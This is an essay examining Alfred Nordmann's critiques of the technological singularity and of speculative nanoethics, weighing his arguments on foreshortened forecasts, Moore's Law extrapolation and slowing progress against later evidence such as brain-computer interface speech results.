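# Alfred Nordmann's "Singular Simplicity" and the critique of speculative ethics

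## The 2008 essay and the nanotechnology debate behind it

Alfred Nordmann's *Singular Simplicity* is a four-page essay against the idea of a technological singularity, the predicted point at which machines exceed human intelligence and improve themselves, so that change becomes extremely fast. It appeared in June 2008 in IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The argument grew out of Nordmann's earlier writing on nanotechnology, the study and making of materials and devices at the scale of billionths of a metre. In *If and Then* (2007), he had attacked the ethicists who were debating what nanotechnology might one day do to human beings. In the essay he directs part of that attack at the singularity, although the claims of the two texts overlap only in part.

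Nordmann is a philosopher and historian of science. His *Curriculum vitae* (2023) lists a doctorate from Hamburg in 1986, two years as research associate to the sociologist of science Robert K. Merton at Columbia University, many years at the University of South Carolina, and a chair in philosophy at the Technical University of Darmstadt from 2002 to 2022. Most of the books he has written or edited are about technology, nanotechnology and the philosophy of science, with a few on Ludwig Wittgenstein and one on the physicist Heinrich Hertz. He came to technology policy in 2004 as rapporteur for a European Union expert group on "converging technologies", the hoped-for merging of nanotechnology with biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. In the 2007 paper he calls himself a "reluctant ethicist", which fits, since much of his complaint is about what grounds anyone has for believing a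 forecast before starting to moralise about it.

### The special report and the essay's claims

The essay appeared in a special report on the singularity. In the introduction, IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture*, the editor Glenn Zorpette explained that the magazine had looked, with a few exceptions, for contributors who were not on record for or against the idea. The neuroscientists Koch and Tononi (2008), in *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, argued that machines could eventually be conscious. The roboticist Rodney Brooks was also confident of conscious machines, while the science writer John Horgan stressed how little anyone understands of the brain. According to a summary published before the report in Nanowerk's *The singularity* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson argued that cheap machines of merely human intellect could put people out of work. Zorpette grouped Nordmann with the physicist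 Richard Jones and the semiconductor researcher Bill Arnold as contributors who would explain where the singularity's believers were short-sighted. The final piece was by Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist whose 1993 essay had launched the modern movement. Zorpette himself compared the believers to the emperor with no clothes, so Nordmann was writing for an editor who already agreed with a good part of his case.

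Nordmann's idea of the singularity is broader than the definition above. He presents it as the logical conclusion of exponential technological growth, and includes in it superintelligent conscious beings, nanorobots that repair the body from inside, direct communication between minds, and finally an endless life for uploaded minds in a virtual paradise. Zorpette describes a clearer mechanism, in which engineers build a computer more intelligent than a human, it designs a better one, and the interval between generations shrinks from years to weeks or days. For Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, the singularity required only the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, by any of several means, although he too opened by asserting that technological progress had accelerated. The nanorobots and the long life come mainly from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted the singularity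 for 2045.

The difference drew complaints at once. In the comments on *Coming soon (or not)*, a post about the special report on Jones's blog, Soft Machines, readers who sympathised with the singularity objected that the articles attributed Kurzweil's personal opinions to everybody. Jones replied that critics could only be expected to address the movement's most prominent spokesman. That is a fair defence of a magazine article, but focusing on Kurzweil limits what the article can show, since a reader could reject uploading and nanorobots and still hold Vinge's central claim about intelligence.

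Nordmann first denies that technological progress has accelerated. He was born in 1956 and thinks that his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw more change that mattered than he has. Even if progress had accelerated, he argues, singularitarians (people who expect the singularity) reach their conclusion only by extending a curve, chiefly Moore's Law, the observed doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. They extend it past any limit that the chip industry would vouch for and into fields where nobody has shown that it holds. He adds that such forecasts draw public debate away from the moral problems that existing technology already raises. Finally, he attributes the popularity of this weak argument to research that now crosses so many disciplines that experts have to take one another's word, which leaves them little incentive to challenge an outrageous claim.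 This remains a suggestion about the sociology of science, since he names no particular project in which it happened.

### Two things called nanotechnology

Nordmann had already met the same mixture of real research and remote promise in nanotechnology, where it was unusually easy to see. During the 2000s, the word "nanotechnology" covered two very different undertakings, and *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, a 2007 essay in The New Atlantis, is a useful guide to both.

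One was a branch of materials science. Researchers at hundreds of companies and universities made particles and coatings with useful properties at very small sizes, and some were already on sale in cosmetics, stain-resistant clothing and antibacterial food containers. The United States government was spending about $1.4 billion a year on this work through the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinated research across more than a dozen agencies.

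The other undertaking was molecular manufacturing, the proposed building of products atom by atom with programmable nanoscale machines. The engineer K. Eric Drexler described it in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. In ordinary chemistry, random thermal motion determines where molecules collide and react. In Drexler's scheme, a tiny programmed device would carry reactive molecules to chosen sites and press them into place one at a time. A machine that could build almost anything this way could also build copies of itself. The promised benefits ranged from factories the size of a microwave oven to devices that would repair damaged cells. Drexler also described a possible disaster, "gray goo", in which self-copying machines consume all living matter.

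Critics disputed early on whether any of this was possible. The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery of a carbon nanomaterial, argued against Drexler between 2001 and 2003 that the manipulating "fingers" would be made of atoms, and so would be too fat to work in the space available and too sticky to let go of what they held. Jones objected instead that Drexler's rigid mechanical designs were wrong for the warm, wet interior of the body, a point he took up again in the special report. He expected small medical devices to develop step by step, on other operating principles. In *The future of nanotechnology*, Jones called the materials work "evolutionary" and Drexler's vision "radical", which are probably the most convenient names for the two.

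Public debate was mostly about the radical kind. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy published *Why The Future Doesn't Need Us* in the magazine Wired, warning that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were "threatening to make humans an endangered species". According to Globeistan's *Techno-pipe dreams*, Joy feared intelligent robots, but his main worry was Drexler's nanotechnology, which might soon make them possible. At the end of the century, nanotechnology was also a more prominent source of utopias and dystopias than artificial intelligence.

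Small advocacy groups kept discussing molecular manufacturing. One was the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which existed to study the technology's consequences and which The New Atlantis described as a two-man operation. Mike Treder, one of the two men, connected the technology to the singularity, the subject of Nordmann's essay, in *Vinge's Singularity* (2008). He reasoned that if nanofactories could put the power of a supercomputer into a grain of sand and link millions of the grains, the hardware for a brute-force approach to superintelligence would be available. He acknowledged that the software and an understanding of how intelligence arises were still missing.

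Nanoethics, the field that studies ethical questions raised by nanotechnology, formed in these years and inherited the confusion. Congress required by law that part of the federal nanotechnology budget go to research on societal and ethical concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". Yet according to The New Atlantis, no federal research money had gone into Drexler's kind of machine as of 2007. University centres at Santa Barbara and Arizona State received most of the support for social research. The journal *NanoEthics* published its first issue in 2007, in which one contributor wondered whether the discipline should exist. The New Atlantis was also doubtful. It pointed out that bioethicists had started from existing medical practices, whereas many nanoethicists were starting from machines that might turn out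 to be impossible.

The exception was toxicity, the one issue on which The New Atlantis saw a broad consensus forming. In 2002 the chemist Vicki Colvin of Rice University reported that her team had found no toxicology studies devoted to synthetic nanomaterials, in a field that was producing more than 12,000 citations a year. Dozens of studies followed, including a widely reported one in which carbon "buckyballs" appeared to damage the brains of fish. But nobody could say which materials persisted in the body, or how to protect factory workers. In the 2007 paper, Nordmann mentions nanoparticle toxicity as a case where patience was rewarded, because ethicists waited for a genuine nanotechnological problem and one arrived. He also complains that talk of molecular manufacturing overshadowed the development of new materials, and reminds readers how much plastics changed the twentieth century.

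### What became of each

By 2026 nobody had built a nanofactory. Jones had once published a list of problems that molecular manufacturing would have to solve, and in a later interview, Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use?*, he said there had not been a great deal of progress. A design program from the company Nanorex had helped with the first three items, he said, but that work seemed to have stopped around 2008, and he knew of no progress on the next two. Experimenters have since managed the elementary step. They have used an inverted form of the scanning tunnelling microscope to add and remove material through reactions in which a mechanical constraint determines where the molecule reacts. That supports Drexler on a point of principle, but it is still a very long way from a machine that makes laptops.

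However, the forecast has not strictly failed. The version that Nordmann attributes to the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology covered the next 20 to 50 years, a period that, counted from 2007, does not begin until 2027. But the sense of urgency was unwarranted, since nobody needed to reorganise the economy for an age of abundance in 2007, and anyone who had tried would have had nothing to work with.

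Nanomaterials came into wide use, often without the "nano" prefix. The Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines against Covid-19 carry their RNA inside lipid nanoparticles. Television makers use quantum dots, semiconductor crystals a few nanometres across, whose discoverers received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2023. But there were extravagant promises in this respectable branch of the field too. Nordmann (2008), in *No Future for Nanotechnology?*, cites a brochure from the US National Cancer Institute, a government agency, as an example of predictions that cancer would be cured by 2015. So sober research and fantasy did not divide neatly into work on materials and work on molecular machines.

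Toxicity research has produced findings about particular substances but no general verdict on nanoparticles. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed one type of carbon nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans and found the evidence insufficient to classify the others. The European Food Safety Authority concluded in 2021 that it could no longer consider titanium dioxide, a white pigment that contains nanoparticles, safe as a food additive, because it could not rule out that the pigment damages DNA. The European Union banned that use the following year. Since 2020, EU chemicals law has also required companies to supply specific safety data on the nanoscale forms of the substances they register. Nordmann thought ethicists should have been attending to this kind of slow, piecemeal work, and his sense of which problems with nanotechnology were real has held up well.

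### From the 2007 paper to the 2008 essay

The 2007 paper grew out of a contribution Nordmann made to a forum on life extension and human enhancement in Oxford in March 2006. Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, Jones's report of a meeting near Edinburgh, describes another occasion when Nordmann made the argument. He surprised a working group on the ethics of enhancement by saying that he was not really in favour of studying the subject. In a manuscript then unpublished, he had asked for a committee of historians and statisticians to assess Kurzweil's thesis of exponential growth, and for a scientific academy to report on whether molecular manufacturing was possible. He was therefore thinking about Kurzweil's thesis well before IEEE Spectrum asked him about the singularity.

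The 2007 paper, a sixteen-page scholarly article, appeared in the first issue of *NanoEthics*. In it, Nordmann criticizes ethicists on both sides of the enhancement debate, those who welcome radically altered human beings and those who recoil from them. Its central idea is the "if-and-then", a statement that opens with a merely possible technology and ends with a consequence that supposedly needs attention now. The 2008 essay contains neither this phrase nor the paper's more philosophical arguments, such as the claim that people cannot intelligibly imagine themselves as something other than they are.

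"Singular Simplicity" shares many of its examples with the earlier paper. Nordmann had already discussed brain-machine interfaces, where a few years' improvement in typing by concentration was extrapolated into a forecast of communication at the speed of speech by 2020. He had also discussed the diagnostic "lab on a chip" and described Moore's Law as a prediction that the chip industry helped to make true. In the paper, these examples show how a speaker comes to drop the word "if". In the essay, written for the engineers who read IEEE Spectrum, he uses the interface and the chip as cases of bad extrapolation, a simpler criticism that needs no theory of ethics.

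Of the two texts, only the 2007 paper addresses how to reason about uncertain AI. It has a short passage on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that since nobody could be sure human-level AI would not exist in 2050, it was important to consider the possibility that it would. Nordmann objects that this turns a lack of certainty into a reason for belief. The 2008 essay discusses superintelligent machines but does not mention Bostrom or argue separately about whether such machines are feasible.

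The claim that progress has slowed first appears in the 2008 essay. In the 2007 paper, Nordmann had only remarked that academic historians of technology did not believe the growth charts, and wished that one of them would publish a rebuttal. In the essay he attempts a small rebuttal himself, using his grandmother's experience as evidence. This is the most vulnerable claim in either text, and his earlier argument doesn't depend on it, because dropping the "if" from a forecast is a mistake whether technology is speeding up or slowing down.

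## How an uncertain "if" becomes a certain "then"

Most of the examples in the 2007 paper are conditional sentences. If machines could read brains, people would need new privacy protections. If machine intelligence led to machines that act on their own, legislators would have to rewrite the criminal codes. Such sentences are harmless as long as they stay conditional. Nordmann objects when the speaker goes on to treat the "if" clause as established.

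Nordmann's clearest example is life extension. He accepts as "perfectly legitimate" the statement that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would face the question whether withholding immortality is tantamount to murder. He contrasts this with a shortened version, in which anyone who questions whether biomedical research can bring about immortality in some relevant period is complicit in murder. The shortened version drops the "if" and replaces the open question with a verdict. The people accused are now those who doubt that there will be a treatment, rather than those who withhold a working one, so a remote possibility has become a duty to support research today.

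No one Nordmann quotes goes quite this far. His footnote cites the Cambridge geneticist Aubrey de Grey, who saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing. That is a claim about value, and someone could accept it and still think the research is hopeless. So the example illustrates the mistake better than it shows that anyone made it.

### Dropping the "if"

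Nordmann calls this move "foreshortening" and gives real examples. In a 1999 brochure for the US National Science and Technology Council, the writer asked readers to consider the claim that nanobiology will lengthen lives, then treated the claim as fact, stating that longer lifetimes "will mean more people on Earth" and wondering how many more the planet could sustain. In the Guardian in January 2006, Madeleine Bunting discussed a prediction that within 30 years people would live to 110 and routinely use brain implants. She argued that this was not far-fetched, because it was the most conservative of a range of scenarios. But any forecast looks moderate beside wilder ones, and Nordmann points out that the article's assessment did not draw on cognitive scientists or medical researchers.

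The mistake is easy to write as a formula, although Nordmann does not do so. For an outcome that can come about only through the technology in question:

P(outcome) = P(if) × P(outcome given if)

Here P(if) is the probability that the technology arrives within the period under discussion, and the last term is the probability of the outcome once it has arrived. Foreshortening sets P(if) to 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that medicine has a 2 percent chance of conquering ageing in the next 50 years, and that if it did, there would be a 90 percent chance of a bitter public dispute over who may have the treatment. The probability of the dispute is then 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018, or 1.8 percent. Someone who drops the "if" puts it at 90 percent, which is 50 times too high. The probability is always exaggerated by a factor of 1 divided by the probability of the "if", so the exaggeration is greatest for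 the least likely technologies.

The formula also helps to explain why intelligent people miss the mistake. Ethicists mostly work on the second term, and even their most careful arguments about what would follow from a cure for ageing have no bearing on whether the cure is coming. Still, a 1.8 percent chance may deserve attention, depending on the stakes and on what else needs attention. Nordmann would probably distrust the 2 percent as well, since he calls the future of cognitive enhancement "unknowable". He describes two further ways of making a remote future seem close, and in both the "if" can remain in the sentence while P(if) rises unnoticed.

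### Plumbing and brain implants

Nordmann found several of his examples in *Better Humans?*, a 2006 collection from the London think tank Demos. Appleton (2006) reported from the launch, in *Can technology make us more or less human?*, that the question was whether enhancement technologies would damage people's sense of their humanity or make them better humans. Nordmann complains that the editors should first have found out which new capabilities anyone was likely to have. Instead, the book opens with visionaries making the case for enhancement, followed by responses from critics, so the technologies seem to be on their way simply because somebody is arguing for them. The editors do mention hype, but their practical suggestions take the technologies for granted.

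One contributor, the bioethicist Arthur Caplan, wrote that agriculture, plumbing, clothes and transport systems are all "attempts by us to transcend our nature". If that is right, a brain implant continues a very old practice, and doubting it seems as odd as doubting plumbing. Nordmann calls this conflation. He replies that plumbing made the world more manageable for limited creatures without changing their limits. Similarly, a lever lets a weak person move a heavy object, but the person stays weak. He distinguishes engineering *for* the body and mind, which includes all the technology he knows of, from engineering *of* the body and mind, which would remove the limits themselves. He adds that agriculture and plumbing are shared infrastructure, whereas the envisioned enhancements would serve one customer at a time.

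This distinction is hard to maintain. Nordmann puts vaccination on the familiar side, although a vaccine changes the body from within, sometimes for decades. In a footnote he expects counter-examples and falls back on technology "known to and understood by me". He also says that the distinction is one of attitudes towards technology and does not depend on how much people change. If so, no one can use it to predict what engineers will be able to build. Still, the success of sewers is no evidence that memory implants will work, because the two depend on different knowledge, and the argument about forecasts needs only this more modest point.

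A similar shift occurs between two senses of "possible". Something is physically possible if it does not contradict the laws of nature, and technically possible if human beings can build it. Nordmann thinks many promises about nanotechnology depend on treating the two as the same. For example, the microscope experiments that supported Drexler on a point of principle are a reason to put P(if) for molecular manufacturing above zero, but they give very little idea of how far above.

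### The burden of proof

Anyone who thinks that global warming threatens human societies has to produce evidence. According to Nordmann, promoters of enhancement have reversed this burden of proof, so that doubters have to justify themselves. He takes his first case from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, who suspected that much opposition to enhancement comes from "status quo bias", an unreasoned preference for how things are. They test for this by asking people who oppose raising human intelligence whether they would also oppose lowering it. Those who oppose both seem to believe that the present level happens to be the best one, and they have to explain why.

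Nordmann calls this a false choice between believing in a perfect human nature and endorsing enhancement. He may be right, but the test does not do what he accuses it of, because it concerns whether greater intelligence would be good, which people can discuss without any view on whether or when the means will exist. He is more convincing when he also blames the opponents of enhancement for accepting the burden and writing lengthy arguments against technologies that nobody has.

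Nordmann contrasts such speculation with forecasts of global warming, which he does not object to acting on. The claim "If current trends continue, the Netherlands will be under water within decades" led people to examine the "if" by asking whether the trend was real, whether it would continue, and whether anyone could stop it, all of which are questions about the past and present. The forecast assumed no scientific breakthrough and no new human capability. Publics and politicians looked for remedies only after persuading themselves of the danger, and nobody, he remarks, was demanding an ethics for life in an underwater world. This standard is severe, because every prediction of an invention assumes that people will learn to do something they cannot yet do. A critic who accepts only forecasts without breakthroughs will recognise a new technology very late.

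Nordmann's reading of a passage about artificial intelligence is the most important test of the charge. The passage comes from *Welcome to a world of exponential change* (Bostrom 2006), a chapter in the same Demos collection. Bostrom wrote that assuming AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was "at least as unwarranted" as assuming the opposite. Any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI therefore made a big assumption that "could well turn out to be false", and he thought it important to consider the alternative, that intelligent machines would exist within 50 years. Nordmann says that this argument infers equal probability from a lack of certainty. He compares it to creationists demanding a place in the classroom because evolutionary biologists cannot offer absolute proof.

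"Equal probability" misdescribes the passage. Bostrom called two opposite flat assumptions unwarranted, which leaves open every probability between the extremes. He also did not foreshorten the conditional, since he asked readers to consider a possibility and never went on to treat it as certain.

Nordmann also paraphrases the quoted words as saying that not being sure something is impossible is reason enough to take it seriously. This is fairer to the quotation, which gives no positive evidence for AI by 2050. An argument that relied on the quotation alone would work equally well for immortality or desktop nanofactories.

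But Bostrom had already given a fuller argument in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000), an article that later appeared in the journal Futures and that Nordmann does not cite. There, almost the same sentences introduce an argument about hardware, software, and input and output. Bostrom took estimates of the brain's processing power that ranged from 100 million to 100 billion MIPS (millions of instructions per second). IBM was planning a supercomputer of over 1 billion MIPS for about 2005, and if speeds doubled every two years, machines would reach the top of the range before 2019. For input and output, cameras, speakers and robotic arms already existed. He admitted that the software was the hard part. One route was to learn from neuroscience how the brain learns and build a system that starts with a toddler's ability to be taught. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, his reply to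 critics of the article, he described himself as having defended a "substantial probability" that machines would outsmart humans within 50 years, which is a much stronger claim than bare possibility.

Some of those reasons do have the faults that Nordmann complains of. Bostrom's other route to the software was to take a frozen brain apart with nano-machines, record every synapse and simulate the result, which makes one speculative technology depend on another. He also reasoned that the software problem must be soluble in principle because human brains exist, but this establishes only physical possibility. The hardware estimate relies on Moore's Law. In the last paragraph of the article, Bostrom wrote that the creation of such minds "will have" consequences for almost every issue of the century, although his argument supported only "would have". Nordmann could have made a reasonable case against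 these weaker parts of Bostrom's argument, but he instead argued against a position that Bostrom did not hold.

### Why nobody checks

Nordmann describes the mistake in the 2007 paper and tries to explain in the 2008 essay why scientists let such claims pass. Experts, he says, meet extraordinary claims within their own discipline with scepticism and even indignation. They find this much harder in a large joint project, where each of them badly wants to believe that their contribution will have wonderful effects when combined with the others. The electronics engineer has to trust the physiologist, and both rely on instruments whose workings they cannot fully see. In this way, he writes, "modest researchers recruit one another into immodest funding schemes".

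The "if" of an ambitious project is a chain of smaller ones. A machine that reads thoughts needs good sensors and a theory of how thoughts relate to events in the brain. The sensor engineer knows how uncertain the sensors are but trusts the theory, and the neuroscientist does the reverse. Each is sensibly cautious about one link and treats the others as nearly certain, so nobody multiplies the probabilities of all the links. This mechanism is plausible and could be tested by asking the members of such a project to estimate each link separately, but Nordmann offers no evidence of that kind.

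A year later he made the same criticism of ethicists. In 2003 three researchers at the University of Toronto had warned that the ethics of nanotechnology was lagging behind the science. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, a two-page commentary in Nature Nanotechnology, replied that ethicists had since filled this gap with at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports, but had opened another because most of this work was too futuristic. Nordmann and his co-author Arie Rip, who studied science policy at the University of Twente, saw this as a market. Funders wanted ethical research in order to build public trust, and ethicists, who like a challenging hypothetical, responded with an "over-supply of speculative ethics". When a philosopher seriously discusses a predicted device, the prediction gains credibility, which is why the most visionary promoters were the first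 to ask for an ethical debate.

Their main example was again the brain implant that reads thoughts. The brain adapts to an implant, and other regions take over functions, so nobody could predict how the combined system would behave. The vision also depended on linguistics and cognitive psychology advancing as fast as sensors had. Meanwhile, surgeons were already treating Parkinson's patients with deep-brain stimulation, which can alter moods and even personalities, but nanoethicists had mostly overlooked it.

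Nordmann and Rip made two recommendations. Ethicists should debate the quality of promises, starting with how the media, university press offices and scientists represent the field. They should also stop discussing "nanotechnology" in the singular, because antibacterial surfaces and regenerative medicine raise different questions. The commentary is more practical than the 2007 paper and corrects it on one point. In the paper, Nordmann claimed that nobody needs to sort good scenarios from bad ones, since one can recognise a reasonable extrapolation by seeing, for example, that it underwrites currently funded research. That is a poor test because, by his own account, extravagant promises attract funding. By 2009 he and Rip acknowledged that ethicists, like policymakers and journalists, have to estimate P(if) to judge which predictions are plausible enough to merit reflection.

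The literature later moved in the direction they wanted. Umbrello (2019), in *Explorative Nanophilosophy as Tecnoscienza*, found that scholars had turned from speculative futures towards ordinary nanotechnology research. He also observed that this research had benefited from the popular support and funding that the speculative promises attracted.

### What speculation is good for

Nordmann's 2007 paper leaves room for two uses of speculation, one of which is the thought experiment. Descartes imagined an evil demon who deceives the senses, and philosophers since have imagined brains in vats. They learn from such stories without believing them. Nordmann similarly recommends asking people whether, if they could pick any body and mind, they would pick roughly the ones they have. He thinks this is an excellent question about human nature, and it requires no forecast. Oxford Martin School's *Speculating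 about technology in ethics* draws nearly the same boundary, using the case of a surgeon and an imaginary drug called Cognitive Enhancer X. Reflecting on the case can teach something about the obligations of people who have others in their care, but too little is known about the drug for it to settle what the Royal College of Surgeons should tell its members today.

The other use is vision assessment, a method that Nordmann takes from the philosopher Armin Grunwald. Critics who use it examine a promised future as a demand on people now. They ask how credible it is, whether it solves a problem that anyone acknowledges, and why it requires people to change. For example, some biomedical researchers treat the cell as a factory whose broken machinery they could repair. A critic can ask how that picture affects people's understanding of themselves without deciding whether repair robots will ever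 work.

The paper's most ambitious claim fits badly with all this. Nordmann holds that it is "strictly speaking impossible to imagine ourselves as something other than we are". People who wish they had no body still want something better for *themselves*, so the present self is always doing the wishing. He also argues that nobody can say what a better humanity would be, because nobody has a standpoint from which to judge whether a world with more Gandhis would be an improvement. He suggests that a crowd of them might start beating one another up. According to Nordmann, people avoid this difficulty by picturing the human being as a technical system and improving it one feature at a time, so that smart becomes smarter and long becomes longer.

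This describes much of the enhancement debate well, but it goes too far as an argument for impossibility. If people could not imagine being different, they could not answer the question about choosing a body and mind that Nordmann himself recommends. He also concedes that improving one feature at a time is intelligible, and many supporters of enhancement want nothing more. The criticism of foreshortening does not depend on this claim of impossibility, and neither does any argument about machines, since forecasting machine intelligence does not require imagining being a machine.

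The replies to Nordmann mostly defend speculation in roles he had partly accepted. Grunwald agreed that reflection on remote technologies can never count as applied ethics, and proposed calling it "explorative philosophy". Its practitioners would first establish what kind of knowledge a vision of the future contains, and then ask what that vision reveals about people and their hopes. This proposal gives up the claim to offer practical guidance, which was the claim Nordmann objected to most.

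Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, disagreed more directly with Nordmann and Rip. Drawing on the history of environmental ethics and looking mainly at computing, she argued that speculation lets neglected values emerge, suggests new ways to frame an issue, and lets people raise questions that would otherwise go unvoiced. These benefits don't depend on the imagined technology arriving, so they are compatible with the 2007 paper's argument about the missing "if". They do count against the 2009 plea for less speculation, because an ethicist who attends only to existing devices may never discover which values those devices leave out. Urueña (2022) later compared four modes of anticipation with Nordmann's criticisms and objected more broadly that the practices Nordmann attacks differ too much for a single verdict to cover them all.

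## The argument against extrapolating technological progress

In "Singular Simplicity", Nordmann claims that progress has not accelerated and also objects to extending trends. His objection could be right even if his historical claim is wrong, as he acknowledges when he grants the acceleration "for the sake of argument".

### Two lifetimes

Nordmann's grandmother saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, plastics, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Since 1956 he has seen the growth of computing, the birth-control pill and a moon landing "with little to come of it". To show how much the earlier inventions mattered, he cites an 80 percent fall in child mortality in industrialised countries during his grandmother's lifetime.

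That statistic shows less difference between the two lifetimes than he supposes. In the United States, infant mortality fell from about 26 deaths per 1,000 births in 1956 to under 7 in 2008, a drop of roughly 75 percent. Progress had hardly slowed in proportional terms, although it had slowed a great deal in the number of lives saved. If 200 children in every 1,000 had once died, an 80 percent fall would save 160 of them, and a further 75 percent fall would save only 30. People looking back on their own lives probably notice the lives saved, but a claim about exponential growth concerns proportions. Nordmann is also mistaken that deaths from stroke continued "practically unabated". The age-adjusted American death rate from stroke had fallen by more than half since the 1960s.

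Nordmann's list of inventions is also easy to dispute. TomC, who commented under the essay in 2009, at first shared Nordmann's impression but gave it up while listing what had changed since about 1957, including pacemakers, container shipping, MRI scanners and satellite navigation. But a longer list doesn't settle the question either, since nobody has said how to compare the value of inventions such as pacemakers and antibiotics.

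Nordmann does better with the productivity chart that he takes to be the main evidence for acceleration. Its line rises slowly from the dawn of humanity until about 1750, then shoots almost straight up. He replies that capitalism began to spread around then, and that new markets and a finer division of labour raise output without any new invention. The economist Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) later supported Nordmann's historical claim better than anything in Nordmann's own essay. Gordon tried to separate the sources of growth, and found that the part of American productivity growth not explained by extra education and capital was fastest between 1920 and 1970 and much slower afterwards.

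The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had helped to found, opposed Nordmann but agreed in *What Singularity?* that a middle-class family of the 1950s lived about as comfortably as one today. It blamed this lack of progress on opponents of technology, who it said find it easiest to attack industries that are easy to tell scare stories about, such as nuclear power, and products that are about to reach consumers. Computing and basic science, it argued, met less resistance and kept advancing. This left an "overhang" of unused knowledge, which the institute thought a bolder culture, possibly China's, could turn into huge advances almost overnight.

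Public opposition helps explain the stagnation of nuclear power, but it hardly explains the slow progress against cancer. The reply is also inaccurate about the science of Nordmann's lifetime. Physicists had a workable quantum electrodynamics by the end of the 1940s, before he was born, and when the reply was written nobody had mapped the connections of a whole human brain. The Foresight Institute's "most obvious example" of what the overhang would release was molecular manufacturing, which has not arrived. Still, an overhang is possible in principle, and where there is one, slow progress in the past is weak evidence that future progress will be slow.

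### Why Moore's Law held

Moore's Law began as an observation about chips, and the semiconductor industry then adopted it as a road map. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, materials and design software at about the same time, and a supplier who is ready years before the others wastes money. Companies therefore aimed for the targets in a shared timetable and spent vast sums on research to meet them. As Nordmann puts it, the law "molded" the development it described. Its success is therefore weak evidence about how other technologies will progress, unless their developers also have a common plan and money on that scale.

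Even inside computers, not every exponential trend lasted. Clock speed, the rate at which a processor steps through its operations, also rose exponentially for decades. It stalled around 2005, even as the number of transistors kept growing, because faster chips ran too hot.

Nordmann accuses singularitarians of extending Moore's Law indefinitely, but Kurzweil expected the law to end. He argued that another kind of hardware would then replace flat silicon chips, as chips had replaced vacuum tubes. Another commenter under Nordmann's essay described technological progress as a series of S-curves, in which each technology starts slowly, grows fast and levels off, and its limit prompts the development of the next. Nordmann doesn't answer this point in the essay, though the pattern doesn't guarantee that a successor will be ready on time.

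Nordmann writes that the worst practice "extrapolates an extrapolation". The forecaster first extends Moore's Law beyond the period in which it has been observed, then assumes that the extended curve also describes another field, such as medicine. The forecast depends on both assumptions, and there is usually no data for the second.

### From typing to speech

Nordmann's main example is the brain-machine interface, a device that turns brain signals into commands for a computer. He reports that people could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute, which he converts to five letters, in 2006. The argument went that if this rate of progress continued, communication between brain and computer would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann doesn't check this projection against the figures, which do not lead to that date.

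The essay does not include the calculation. At Nordmann's eight bits a letter and with five letters to a word, speech at 150 words a minute comes to 150 × 5 × 8 = 6,000 bits a minute, or 150 times the 2006 figure of 40. "This rate of progress" could mean a fixed yearly increase, which would be (40 − 2) / 4 = 9.5 bits a minute, or a fixed doubling time. Going from 2 to 40 takes 4.3 doublings, which over four years is one about every 11 months.

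| Assumed growth | Bits a minute in 2020 | Reaches the speed of speech |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5 more bits each year | 173 | after more than 600 years |
| Doubling every 11 months | about 1.4 million | 2012 or 2013 |
| Doubling every 23 months | 6,000 | 2020 |

The forecast's date of 2020 requires a doubling time of 23 months. That is within the 18 to 24 months that Nordmann gives for Moore's Law, but it does not match the brain data. The forecasters may have had other reasons for choosing 2020, but the date seems to come from the chip industry. If so, the forecast is a purer case of extrapolating an extrapolation than Nordmann realised. In any case, two measurements are too few to establish which kind of curve the data follow.

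Nordmann himself objected that users had to concentrate hard to send each bit, which made the procedure far more tedious than talking. He wrote that researchers would have to know much more about how specific thoughts correspond to physical processes in the brain to turn the device into a true "mind-machine interface".

According to the review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* (2025), patients with implants communicated until 2020 by moving a cursor or clicking on letters. *The evolution of speech communication devices for anarthria* (2026) describes a participant who typed 27 correct characters a minute this way. That is 216 bits a minute, slightly above the straight line and far below speech. Researchers then began recording from the areas of the motor cortex that control the face and mouth while a paralysed person tried to speak,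 and trained software to recognise the words. In 2023 one team reached 78 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, and another reached 62 with a vocabulary of 125,000. Natural conversation is about 160 words a minute. The 23-month curve predicted 78 words a minute by early 2018, so the optimists' forecast was about five years too early.

Since then, published results have improved more in reliability than in speed. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) describes one man with ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. Over nearly two years, he used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words a minute and judged 92 percent of his sentences to be at least mostly correct. When researchers gave him words to say, the system got more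 than 99 percent of them right. In September 2026, the company Paradromics announced that the first participant in its trial had talked with her grandchildren by phone, choosing her own words.

All these systems decode attempted speech. Because attempting to speak can be tiring, *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025) reports a test in which three people with impaired speech imagined saying sentences instead. The software got between 14 and 33 percent of the words wrong with a vocabulary of 50 words, and between 26 and 54 percent wrong with 125,000 words, which two of the three tried. A team in Shanghai has since announced better figures for a woman with ALS, according to Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026). She produced about 110 Mandarin characters a minute in silent speech, with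 over 90 percent accuracy, but she is a single patient and the team has not published a paper.

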